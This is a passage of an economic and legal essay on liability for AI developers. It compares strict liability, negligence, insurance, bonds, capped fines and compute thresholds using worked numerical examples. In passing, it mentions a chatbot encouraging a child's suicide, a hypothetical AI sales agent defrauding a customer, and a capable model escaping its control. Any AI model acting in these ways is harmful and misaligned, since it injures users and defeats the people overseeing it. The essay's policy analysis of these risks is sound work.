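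He also rejects limiting strict liability to dangerous capabilities. Designing new pathogens clearly counts as dangerous and sending email efficiently does not, but finding flaws in software is harder to classify. Classifying such capabilities would require the same weighing of risks and benefits that negligence already involves.

The two sides are closer on plain malfunctions. If a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, Ramakrishnan would let the jury find negligence from that fact alone, so his rule would come close to strict liability in such cases. They disagree mainly about models that do what they were built to do and help someone cause harm.

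### An open-weight model for attackers and defenders

A model that finds software flaws is a good test of both positions. Suppose a developer can keep the model on its own servers or publish the weights so that anyone can run it. Attackers are expected to do $20 million of damage with the model if it stays closed and $50 million if it is published. Publishing also brings the developer $10 million of extra business and helps defenders, who pay the developer nothing, prevent some other damage.

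| | Defenders prevent $80 million of damage | Defenders prevent $5 million of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on society of publishing | Gain of $60 million | Loss of $15 million |
| Strict liability | Developer keeps it closed | Developer keeps it closed |
| Negligence that covers only precautions | Developer publishes | Developer publishes |
| Negligence that also covers release | Developer publishes | Developer keeps it closed |

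Strict liability leads to the same decision in both columns because the developer pays for the extra $30 million of attacks and earns nothing from the extra defence. Negligence as Weil describes it leads to the opposite decision in both columns. Ramakrishnan's version leads to the right decision in each, provided that the court can tell the two cases apart.

Ramakrishnan calls the effect of AI on the balance between attack and defence an open empirical question. If a court cannot answer it, the choice between rules depends on which mistake is worse. With these numbers, the possible loss is $60 million under strict liability and $15 million under narrow negligence. For a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, narrow negligence would probably risk the larger loss. The comparison also changes as rivals publish similar models, because another release then adds less to what attackers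 can already do and there is less reason to discourage it.

These incentives can reverse when it is hard to prove which model an attacker used. If a model runs on the developer's servers, logs can show who used it for an attack. If the weights are public, victims may never learn which model was used. Suppose attacks cause $20 million in damage if the model stays closed and $50 million if the weights are published, but victims can prove only a quarter of the damage from the open model and all of it from the closed one. Under strict liability, the developer then pays $20 million if it keeps the model closed and only $12.5 million if it publishes the weights.

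Under Ramakrishnan's version of negligence, a developer that takes due care and keeps the model closed pays nothing. In the right-hand column, the developer keeps the model closed because publishing it would be a breach that would cost $12.5 million and earn only $10 million. But if victims could prove only one attack in ten, the developer would publish under either rule.

### Harm that victims cannot prove or cannot sue over

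The same difficulty affects how careful a developer is. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a victim may never find out that a criminal used AI to steal their bank password. The table shows how the running example changes when victims recover only part of the $9 billion of external harm. The negligence columns assume that a developer that falls short of due care owes damages for the whole accident.

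| Share of external harm recovered | Safety spending, strict liability ($ million) | Accident risk | Safety spending, negligence ($ million) | Accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 149.8 | 0.5% | 149.8 | 0.5% |
| Half | 119.9 | 0.9% | 149.8 | 0.5% |
| A quarter | 93.6 | 1.5% | 93.6 | 1.5% |
| None | 34.7 | 5.0% | 34.7 | 5.0% |

Under strict liability, a developer's spending on precautions falls gradually as victims recover less of the harm. Even so, recovering a quarter of the harm is enough to turn the model from a net loss to society of $234.7 million into a net gain of $52.6 million, because the cheapest precautions remove most of the risk. Under negligence, spending does not fall until victims recover less than about 34% of the harm. A developer that takes due care owes no damages, and this saving is large enough to justify the spending even when much of the harm can't be proved.

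That advantage depends on what the plaintiff has to prove. In principle, a plaintiff in a negligence case must prove that the careless part of the developer's conduct caused the injury. If the developer skipped a round of testing, the plaintiff must show that the test would have led to a safer model or to no release. A developer that falls slightly short of due care would then owe only for the few accidents that its shortfall caused, and its spending would decline just as it does under strict liability. Weil argues that the opacity of AI models makes this causal link very hard to prove. Ramakrishnan answers that judges often relax the requirement when they have strong evidence of carelessness, as they did in asbestos litigation. It is uncertain whether they will do so for AI, but if they do, negligence keeps its advantage.

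Some harm leaves the victim with no legal claim, because negligence law mainly covers physical injury and property damage, and covers financial and emotional harm only in limited situations. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a sales agent built on an AI model that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. The customer could sue a human agent for fraud, but the AI is not a legal person, and its developer may have had no duty to protect the customer from a purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care to AI conduct that would be a tort or a crime if a person did it. Weil's Rhode Island bill reaches a similar result by making the developer liable if neither the user nor anyone who modified the model intended or could have foreseen the conduct.

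Damage to elections or to public information is harder still for liability to cover, because it spreads over millions of people and may injure none of them in a way a court recognises. Liability gives a developer no reason to prevent such harm. It may even draw safety staff away from preventing it, for the same reason that a bonus for benchmark scores draws them away from unmeasured work.

### When it pays not to look

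A developer learns about many of its model's dangers by looking for them. But its findings can help a plaintiff prove that the model caused an injury and that the developer knew of the risk, and they may also lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious flaw in using liability to govern AI, because society relies on developers to discover new risks.

Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of containing a hidden flaw that would cause $100 million of harm. A free test would reveal the flaw, and a $10 million repair would halve the harm. Victims could prove 60% of their losses with the test records and 10% without them.

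If the developer does not test, it expects to pay 0.2 × 10% × $100 million, or $2 million. If it tests, it expects to pay 0.2 × ($10 million + 60% × $50 million), or $8 million. It is therefore better off not testing, although testing and repair would leave society $8 million better off on average. If victims could always prove their losses, the developer would expect to pay $20 million without the test and $12 million with it, so it would test.

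Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would only partly solve the problem. Victims would no longer have to show what the developer knew, but they would still have to prove that the model caused the harm. That proof is worth more to them under strict liability, so the developer has more reason to avoid creating it. Evidence of what the developer knew could also still increase the damages. He proposes regulation that lets public bodies or neutral experts check that developers are investigating.

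One form of strict liability can also discourage developers from adding safety measures. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, examines a rule that makes a manufacturer pay whenever a product fails to do what its maker plainly intended. If a developer adds a filter to block harmful content, every harmful item that gets through counts as a malfunction, however good the filter is. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax". A developer whose filter cut expected harm from $10 million to $1 million could owe the remaining $1 million, but might have owed nothing under this rule without the filter.

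Lawsuits can also uncover information. A plaintiff who has to prove negligence has a reason to search a company's records, and Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that private suits have helped to start car recalls. He also cites studies that found that litigation deters companies more through harm to their reputation than through the payments. A developer that fears bad publicity more than damages may investigate more than the $8 million calculation suggests, or it may be more careful about what it writes down.

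### Evidence from childbirth and vaccines

The theory assumes that people respond to changes in what they might owe. The evidence is less developed than the theory, and in 2002 Shavell described the empirical work on liability and accidents as "somewhat limited". Medicine offers one of the better tests, because American states changed their malpractice laws at different times. Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod's *First Do No Harm?* (2008) used records of millions of US births from 1989 to 2001 to compare states that changed their laws with other states.

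Currie and MacLeod studied two reforms with opposite effects on doctors' liability. Some states capped damages for pain and suffering, which reduced what a doctor could owe for a mistake. Others limited joint and several liability, a rule that lets a victim collect the full damages from any one of several wrongdoers. Victims tend to use that rule to pursue the party with the most money, often the hospital, so limiting it leaves doctors more exposed to liability for their own mistakes. Currie and MacLeod found that complications of labour and the use of procedures such as caesarean sections rose after states capped damages and fell after they limited joint and several liability.

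Supporters of the caps had expected the opposite. They thought doctors performed unnecessary procedures to protect themselves from lawsuits and would stop once the threat receded. The results suggest that some procedures were themselves a risk to patients, and that doctors used them more freely when mistakes cost less. For AI, this suggests that counting visible precautions is a poor way to measure care. A developer under more legal pressure might reduce risk by doing less, for example by giving a model fewer permissions, and a regulator who only counted safety measures would miss it.

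The study supports the claim that care responds to the marginal cost of an accident. It cannot settle the dispute between Weil and Ramakrishnan, because doctors were subject to negligence liability before and after the reforms, and an obstetrician has little control over how many women give birth. Births are also frequent, and doctors broadly agree on how to manage them. A developer facing a new kind of accident has no such standard to follow, so its response could be weaker or more erratic.

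Vaccines are a better guide to the activity level. Ramakrishnan cites the legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom, who found that the American vaccine market revived after legislation shielded manufacturers from liability. Research flourished, and several new vaccines won approval. Vaccines protect people who never buy them, and Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability suppresses activities of this kind. But this is the history of one market, and other things changed in the same years. A developer whose AI model brings large profits and smaller unpaid benefits might not respond in the same way.

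### A strict-liability bill for catastrophes

In 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill for state legislatures to adopt. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would declare the development, training and release of frontier AI models abnormally dangerous and make their developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. In its supporting summary (Future of Life Institute, 2026), the institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when developers keep the evidence inside their labs.

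The bill counts harm as catastrophic if it includes at least one of the following:

- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months

The bill counts deaths and injuries from a single event or over twelve months across all of a developer's models, so a hundred separate deaths could count as much as one disaster. It covers developers that have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that each state could change. It exempts users, cloud providers and companies that build products on someone else's model, though they could still be liable under other laws. It also bars developers from using contracts to pass the cost on to these groups.

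In the running example, a $10 billion accident that did more than $1 billion of property damage would fall under the bill. A developer able to pay would then have the full incentive Weil wants when deciding how careful to be and how many releases to make. Existing law would still apply to smaller accidents. The threshold also creates a strong incentive to keep property damage below it, because a developer that reduced an accident's property damage from $1.1 billion to $0.9 billion would escape strict liability for all of it.

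The bill makes no allowance for benefits to other people, so Ramakrishnan's objection fully applies. A developer that publishes a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release, including those caused by modified versions. If an attack using the software-security model from the earlier example could be catastrophic, the developer would have to pay for the damage, with no reduction for the attacks that defenders had prevented. The five-year limit reduces this liability. The bill sets no similar limit for closed models, so it slightly favours publishing weights where the danger may appear late.

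Several developers may have contributed to the same model, for example if one trained it and another extended its abilities. The bill holds them jointly and severally liable. Currie and MacLeod's study found that limiting this rule made childbirth safer. If victims always collected from the richest developer, the others would have less reason to be careful. The bill tries to prevent this by letting a developer that has paid recover money from the others according to how much each contributed to the harm. This restores the incentive only if a court can determine each developer's contribution and the others can pay.

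### The lawsuits so far

Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to American AI developers today, according to Ramakrishnan. Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. If it is, product liability law would also apply, and that law imposes strict liability in some respects. In 2025 a federal court in Florida ruled that a chatbot made by Character Technologies was a product and let a family's case go ahead. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle that case and four related ones.

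The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that the company cut planned safety evaluation from months to one week to launch before Google. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly, including for its effects on users' mental health. Its test record is therefore part of its defence, which gives developers some reason to keep such records.

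The number of cases is growing quickly. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October 2026. Three of the new private suits came from the campaign group Tech Justice Law (2026), including one over the death of a 15-year-old. *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (Gibson, 2026) reports that they claim both negligence and product liability, so the plaintiffs do not have to rely on one rule.

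Most viable tort claims end in a settlement, and the rest can take years to reach a final judgment. A settlement costs the developer money but produces no ruling on how much testing would have been enough, so developers have to guess what counts as due care. Shavell notes that an injurer who fears a mistaken verdict may take more than due care, so for a while this uncertainty could make some developers more careful than a clear standard would.

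## When harm exceeds what a developer can pay: insolvency, insurance and capped fines

A court can order a developer to pay for all the harm its model causes, but victims can collect only what the developer owns. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could owe more than it can pay. Even a company with billions of dollars is judgment-proof if its worst possible accident would cost more than it has.

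Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion of assets whose model could cause $200 billion of harm. The risk is 2% if the developer does nothing, and the developer can reduce it by choosing one of three safety regimes. The table treats each price as the regime's full cost and adds the damages that a strictly liable developer would expect to pay.

| Safety regime | Price ($ million) | Risk | Total expected cost if the developer can pay $200 billion ($ million) | Total expected cost if it can pay only $5 billion ($ million) |
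|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

A developer that could pay in full would choose the comprehensive regime. The developer with $5 billion stops at the basic regime, so expected harm is $2 billion instead of $200 million. Upgrading to the advanced regime would cost it another $40 million and avert $1 billion of expected harm, but would reduce its own expected payments by only $25 million.

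The developer would behave better even with far less than $200 billion to lose. It would pay for the advanced regime if it had more than $8 billion to lose, and for the comprehensive one if it had more than $37.5 billion to lose.

In the running example, a developer that could lose at most $5 billion in an accident would spend $115.1 million on safety whether the accident does $10 billion or $100 billion of harm, because it would not pay for harm beyond its assets. The best amount for society is $149.8 million in the first case and $264.9 million in the second.

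Judgment-proof developers get a small discount on safety, because victims cannot later collect the money spent on it. If the chance of bankruptcy is 1%, a dollar of safety effectively costs the developer 99 cents. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that this discount matters less for rarer accidents, so it does little to prevent catastrophes.

### What negligence can add

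If a court applies negligence and sets due care at the advanced regime, the developer in Ramakrishnan's example can spend $50 million on that regime and avoid liability, however large the harm. Stopping at the basic regime would cost it $60 million, so it chooses the advanced one.

But if the court sets due care at the comprehensive regime, which is best for society, complying costs the developer $200 million, while staying at the basic regime and risking bankruptcy costs it only $60 million, so the developer would not comply. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both of the stricter regimes, but with these numbers the incentive is large enough only for the advanced one.

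A court would therefore have to set the standard below the ideal to get the most safety out of this developer. It would also have to know the developer's finances, and a standard low enough for a poor developer would be too lenient for a rich one.

The developer must also expect the court to recognise its care. It will buy the advanced regime only if it expects a better than 60% chance that a jury would then clear it of negligence. A modest improvement in the odds is not enough in this example, although Ramakrishnan argues that it would matter when the stakes are so high. A jury that has just heard about $200 billion of harm may also be reluctant to find that the developer was careful.

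This is in tension with Ramakrishnan's proposal to let juries infer negligence from an obvious malfunction, which Ramakrishnan accepts would leave a developer only a small chance of escaping liability. The proposal would help victims of ordinary accidents, but it would return the developer in the example to the basic regime.

Ramakrishnan has a second argument for negligence, based on how companies make decisions. A company's top lawyer can tell its executives that following best practice on testing may save the company from ruin. The lawyer can't say this under strict liability, so Ramakrishnan expects lawyers and compliance staff to have less influence. This is plausible, but Ramakrishnan offers no evidence of how large the effect would be.

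### Fines with a ceiling

A cap on fines has the same effect as limited assets, except that a legislature chooses the limit. In the running example, the developer loses $1 billion of its own in an accident and spends $34.7 million on safety. A fine of $1 million per accident raises its loss by a tenth of a percent, so it spends about $50,000 more. A fine of $1.5 billion raises its spending to $80.5 million and cuts the risk of an accident from 5% to 2%. The fine would have to equal the full $9 billion of external harm to bring spending to the social optimum.

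American caps are close to the bottom of this range. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* gives California's limit as $1 million per violation. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) sets a limit of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, effective January 1, 2027. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The last column of the table shows what would happen in the running example if every accident drew the maximum fine.

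| Jurisdiction | Maximum fine | Extra safety spending |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $50,000 |
| New York, later violations | $3 million | $150,000 |
| EU, developer with $50 billion turnover | $1.5 billion | $45.8 million |

That column makes all three laws look better than they are, because they punish breaches of their rules rather than accidents. In California and New York, a developer can be fined for failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident or departing from its own safety framework. A developer that did none of these things would owe no fine under these provisions, even if its model caused a $10 billion disaster.

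Fines for breaking a safety framework could still make a developer more careful, but the developer writes the framework and can avoid fines by promising less. Breaking a promise may also be cheaper than keeping it. If a promised test costs $5 million and skipping it counts as one violation, a developer that skips it and pays California's maximum fine of $1 million saves $4 million. Whether skipping the test saves money therefore depends on how courts count violations.

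Both states considered higher caps. Amendments to California's bill cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly analysis. An earlier version of New York's law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026), allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Even a $30 million fine for every accident would add only about $1.5 million of safety spending in the running example. The cuts probably matter more for reporting, because hiding an incident could easily be worth between $1 million and $10 million to a developer.

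Low caps also make it harder to discourage the worst conduct. Marginal deterrence is the extra penalty a wrongdoer faces for doing something worse, and it disappears once the penalty has reached its maximum. Suppose a developer gains $1.5 million by reporting an incident late and $2 million by never reporting it. If a court fines it $1 million in either case, it keeps $0.5 million by reporting late and $1 million by never reporting, so it never reports. If the court fines late reporting only $400,000, the developer keeps $1.1 million by reporting late, so it reports. Both state laws tie the fine to the severity of the violation, so courts can fine lesser offences less, but the cap limits how far apart the fines can be.

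Bankruptcy removes marginal deterrence in the same way. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but one disaster would destroy $1 trillion of property and the other $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would cost the developer everything it has, so it chooses whichever release earns more.

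### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil has proposed making developers pay some of this missing liability before a catastrophe happens, while they still have the money. If an AI system causes a small accident that could have been an uninsurable disaster, the court would add punitive damages to reflect that risk.

Suppose, in Ramakrishnan's example, that the weakness behind the catastrophe is 20 times as likely to cause a smaller accident costing $100 million, and that each safety regime reduces both risks by the same proportion. Ordinary compensation for the smaller accidents raises the developer's effective stake from $5 billion to $7 billion, which is still too little for the developer to go beyond the basic regime. Adding $2 billion in punitive damages for each smaller accident raises the stake to $47 billion and makes the comprehensive regime the cheapest choice.

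American law currently limits this use of punitive damages. Courts award them for outrageous conduct, such as reckless indifference to other people's rights, so a developer that was unlucky or slightly careless would not owe them. The US Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional, and $2 billion is 20 times the compensation here. An award of nine times the compensation, or $900 million, would bring the developer only to the advanced regime.

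The proposal depends most on the link between small accidents and large ones. A developer could stop a chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice without making it any harder for a more capable model to escape its control. If the worst failures give no warning, there will be no near misses to punish. Punitive damages would also make developers even less willing to investigate small accidents.

### When insurance restores the incentive

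Governments could require developers to insure against harm they cannot pay for. Such developers have little reason to buy this insurance voluntarily, because they would be paying to cover losses that would otherwise fall on victims.

Insurance moves the loss from the developer to the insurer, which by itself makes the developer less careful, an effect economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if insurers do enough to offset this effect. They can charge riskier customers more, inspect them, make them bear part of each loss or refuse to cover them. Insurers can also pay for safety research, as American car insurers did when they jointly funded an institute that crash-tests cars.

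The running example shows why the premium matters so much. A policy covers the $9 billion of external harm, and the developer still bears its own $1 billion loss.

| Situation | Safety spending ($ million) | Risk | Premium ($ million) | Developer's payoff ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, developer pays for all harm | 149.8 | 0.5% | 0 | 100.2 |
| No insurance, developer cannot pay for external harm | 34.7 | 5% | 0 | 215.3 |
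| Premium tracks conduct | 149.8 | 0.5% | 45.0 | 100.2 |
| Flat premium that covers expected claims | 34.7 | 5% | 450.0 | −234.7 |

If the premium fully reflects each change in the developer's risk, the developer has the same incentive to be safe as one that pays for all the harm itself. If the premium reflected only half of each change, the developer would still spend $119.9 million on safety, and the risk would be 0.9%.

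A flat premium has only a level effect. For a developer that could have paid for the harm without insurance, such insurance removes an incentive that liability had provided. A judgment-proof developer never had that incentive, and the $450 million premium in the table only drives it out of business.

Insurance can improve safety without covering the whole catastrophe. In Ramakrishnan's example, the developer buys the comprehensive regime once it has $37.5 billion at stake. It already has $5 billion to lose, so a policy covering the next $32.5 billion would be enough if the premium accurately reflected the developer's conduct. But the insurer must be able to pay that amount. Otherwise it will be judgment-proof too and have too little reason to monitor the developer.

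Trout expects insurance to help most with large accidents that injure strangers. Customers can avoid a product that harms its users, so its maker already has some reason to be careful. But large accidents are rare, so an insurer may have no past claims to study and little idea what to charge. Critics of regulation by insurance have found cases where insurers undercharged to win business, and others where they encouraged customers to meet requirements superficially or hide information.

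Trout therefore recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks from a few large developers. A single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it covers, would have no competitors to undercut. Trout would ban "pure captives", insurers owned by the one company they insure, because they would leave the risk with the developer. Trout works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and so has a commercial interest in the subject, although the company did not fund the research.

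### Bonds for Texas oil wells

The strongest evidence that compulsory cover can work comes from Texas. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studies a 2001 law that required every oil and gas producer in the state to post a bond. Most producers bought a surety bond, an insurer's promise to pay the state up to a fixed amount if the producer goes out of business and leaves pollution behind. An insurer that pays can demand the money back from the producer, so a bond causes less moral hazard than ordinary insurance.

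The industry had a serious judgment-proof problem. In 2001 it had more than 5,000 producers, most with revenue below $1 million a year. Boomhower reports in an earlier version of the study, part of *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), that the state collected only about a third of the fines it imposed in 2001 and 2002, and that the most common reason for nonpayment was that the company had closed and had no assets. Under an earlier bond requirement, producers with a clean four-year record could pay a flat $100 a year instead of posting a bond, and most did.

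The new bonds were fairly small. A producer could cover up to 10 wells with a $25,000 bond and up to 99 wells with a $50,000 bond. Insurers typically charged 1% to 2.5% of the bond's value each year, but the rate could exceed 10% or 15% for producers with weak finances or a poor safety record. A $25,000 bond might cost a safe producer $250 to $625 a year and a risky one more than $2,500.

Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The regulator had assigned the renewal months, and producers could not change them. Boomhower could therefore compare producers that had just come under the rule with similar producers that had not yet.

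Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* reports that the requirement raised the share of producers leaving the industry by 5.3 to 6.6 percentage points, from about 10%. Small producers accounted for most of the increase. Among the smallest fifth, 28.3% left in the year the requirement took effect, up from 16.5% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the share went from 7.0% to 7.1%. The smallest 80% of producers also cut their output by about 5% on average.

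Pollution fell too. Producers that closed left 65% fewer unplugged wells per site, and violations of water protection rules fell by about 25%. Well blowouts, in which a driller loses control of the pressure, fell by 69%. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on exit because it mostly compares Texas before and after the law, and other changes at the same time could have contributed to the declines. When Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall in blowouts was 51%, with a wide margin of error.

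The bonds affected both how carefully producers worked and which producers stayed in business. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that violations fell partly because small producers cut back and those with the worst records left, which shifted production to larger companies that followed the rules. The study therefore does not show how much safer any one producer became. Boomhower points out that if insurers could not observe care at all, premiums would act like a tax on operating in the industry, and all the benefit would come from producers leaving it.

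The bonds did not cover the full cleanup cost. A $25,000 bond for 10 wells provides $2,500 per well, while NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* puts the typical cost of plugging one at $20,000 to $180,000. In 2015, bonds covered only a sixth of Texas's cleanup costs, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021). A small bond can evidently change behaviour if its price depends on risk, but taxpayers may still have to pay most of the cleanup costs.

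Companies can also pass a liability on to someone who cannot pay it. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman) found that American oil and gas producers often transfer low-revenue wells to companies that earn less, and that the new owners are less likely to plug them. An AI developer could similarly move a risky model into a subsidiary or sell it to a start-up with few assets. To prevent this, a bond requirement would have to stay with the model when it changes hands.

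Insurers in Texas could compare thousands of producers doing much the same work. An AI bond would be much harder to price because only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and their methods change every year. Its premium might therefore act mainly as a charge for taking part.

### Making other developers share the bill

A government could also make developers insure one another. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a developer causes a catastrophe it cannot fully pay for, the rest of the industry should cover the remainder. Developers would then have a reason to watch their rivals and share safety tools with them.

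Suppose five developers, each with $5 billion, face the choice in Ramakrishnan's example. Upgrading from the basic to the advanced regime would cost one of them $40 million but save it only $25 million. The upgrade would also save each of the other four $25 million, because it halves the chance that they lose their own $5 billion. Those four would gain $100 million in total, so they could easily cover the $15 million shortfall or pressure the developer to upgrade. Even with perfect cooperation, the five would stop at the advanced regime, because together they have only $25 billion at stake.

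The scheme changes little for a developer that acts alone, which still loses only $5 billion if its own model causes the catastrophe. Friedman would divide the bill by each developer's level of risk, judged by measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. Testing models more carefully lowers none of these, so such a formula would discourage growth without rewarding care. A formula that included audit results or past incidents could do both.

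Friedman mainly guards against moral hazard by requiring the responsible developer to exhaust its own money before the others pay. Friedman also considers capping the developer's share below that point, because bankruptcy might destroy valuable safety work or put dangerous technology in worse hands. In the example, a $900 million cap would leave the developer with so little to lose that it would not buy even the basic regime.

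Legal limits on what a developer must pay raise a similar concern. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for nuclear accidents at the maximum insurance the industry can get. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, note that this helps victims get paid quickly but does nothing to limit the harm. A cap below what a developer could pay would make the developer judgment-proof by law.

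### When a developer is worth more than a trillion dollars

Friedman wrote in October 2025 that no AI company could likely pay for a catastrophe on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which cost an estimated $125 billion, or of the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. Katrina's estimated cost is about 7% of that valuation.

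Owners with that much to lose would buy the comprehensive regime in Ramakrishnan's example, even under strict liability. Insurance for $32.5 billion would add little to their incentive. For accidents that cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, the most valuable developers may therefore no longer be judgment-proof, and the difficulty of proving harm in court may weaken their incentives more than a lack of assets does.

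But a company's market value is what investors will pay for its future profits, and it could collapse after a disaster. If it fell to $50 billion before the first verdict, victims could not collect much more than that. The fall would still hurt the owners, so fear of it could make them careful. The size of the fall would depend on how investors reacted, though, and might have little to do with the harm to other people.

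The harm from larger disasters can exceed even these valuations. In Ramakrishnan's choice between a 1% risk of a $1 trillion disaster and a 1% risk of a $5 trillion one, the second adds $40 billion of expected harm. But a strictly liable company worth $1.75 trillion would expect to lose only $7.5 billion more, so it would choose the more dangerous release if that earned it an extra $8 billion.

High valuations also don't make smaller developers more careful. If liability makes the largest companies take more care, their costs rise, while a company with few assets can build a similar model without paying for the same precautions. Compulsory insurance or bonds would do most to change the behaviour of these smaller companies, but the Texas evidence suggests that some would leave the industry.

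## Compute thresholds: duties that begin at a fixed amount of training

A law that makes developers insure, test or report needs a rule for deciding which developers it covers. Several legislatures base this rule on the amount of computation used to train a model, which a developer can estimate before training starts. The ARCH Act would set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. California and New York already have laws with the same threshold, and the European Union uses 10²⁵.

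### What the laws count

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The law journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares it to the distance a car has travelled, not its speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that rate, 20,000 chips would need about two and a half weeks to reach 10²⁵ operations and half a year to reach 10²⁶.

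Lawmakers use this number as a proxy for what a model can do. A model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly as its training compute grows, a pattern researchers call "scaling laws". Practical abilities also improve, but less predictably. For example, GPT-3 models could barely do arithmetic until training compute reached around 2 × 10²² operations, when scores jumped.

| | European Union | California | New York |
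|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Duties above it | Notify the European Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from theft | Publish a short report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Publish a short report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
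| Revenue test for further duties | None | More than $500 million in the previous year | More than $500 million in the previous year |
| Further duties | None | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of risk assessments; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | California's further duties, plus filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs |
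| Position in December 2026 | In force | In force | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

The EU amended its AI Act in May 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51* from July 2026 still contains the 10²⁵ threshold. Fines became possible on August 2, 2026, but developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

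The California and New York laws share most of their wording (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025; New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Both count compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York first defined large developers by compute, but an amendment replaced this with California's revenue test (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Illinois has a similar law that takes effect in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). Congress has not passed any of the three frontier AI bills before it (compared in Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

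Because of the revenue test, the most expensive American duties apply only to developers above both the compute and revenue thresholds. A start-up with $50 million of revenue that trains above 10²⁶ operations still has to publish the short report, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It would not face New York's fines for breaking these rules, which apply only to large developers.

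### Why one developer stops at the line and another ignores it

A threshold like this creates a notch, a point at which total cost jumps as soon as someone crosses it. Suppose a set of duties costs a developer $20 million and applies to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Let *C* be training compute in units of 10²⁶, and let a small developer's payoff in millions of dollars be

200√C − 80C.

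The first term is what the model earns, which rises more slowly as the model grows, and the second is the cost of training it. Without the law, the developer stops where one more unit earns what it costs, so 100/√C = 80 and *C* is 1.56. Its payoff is then $125 million, compared with $120 million if it stopped at 1. With the law, the developer stays at 1 because crossing the line would gain it $5 million and cost it $20 million.

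A larger developer has a payoff of 400√*C* − 100*C*. It earns the most at *C* = 4, where its payoff is $400 million, compared with $300 million at *C* = 1. It pays the $20 million for the duties and still trains at 4, because the duties cost the same at 2, 4 or 10. The table adds a charge of $20 million per unit of compute.

| | Small developer: compute | Small developer: payoff ($ million) | Large developer: compute | Large developer: payoff ($ million) |
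|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 1.56 | 125 | 4 | 400 |
| $20 million of duties above 1 | 1 | 120 | 4 | 380 |
| Charge of $20 million per unit | 1 | 100 | 2.78 | 333 |

The charge is a marginal incentive on compute, so the large developer shrinks its training run by about 30%. The threshold does not change the size of that run, although the legislature was presumably worried about larger runs.

If a developer with payoff a√C − bC would choose *C\** without the law, and *C\** is above 1, then crossing is worth

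b(√C\* − 1)².

With *b* at 80, this is less than $20 million for every *C\** below 2.25. Developers that would otherwise have used between 1 and 2.25 therefore all stop at 1. Economists call this pile-up bunching, and it leaves a gap just above the threshold. The gap grows if training gets cheaper but the duties do not. With *b* at 8, it would run from 1 to 6.7.

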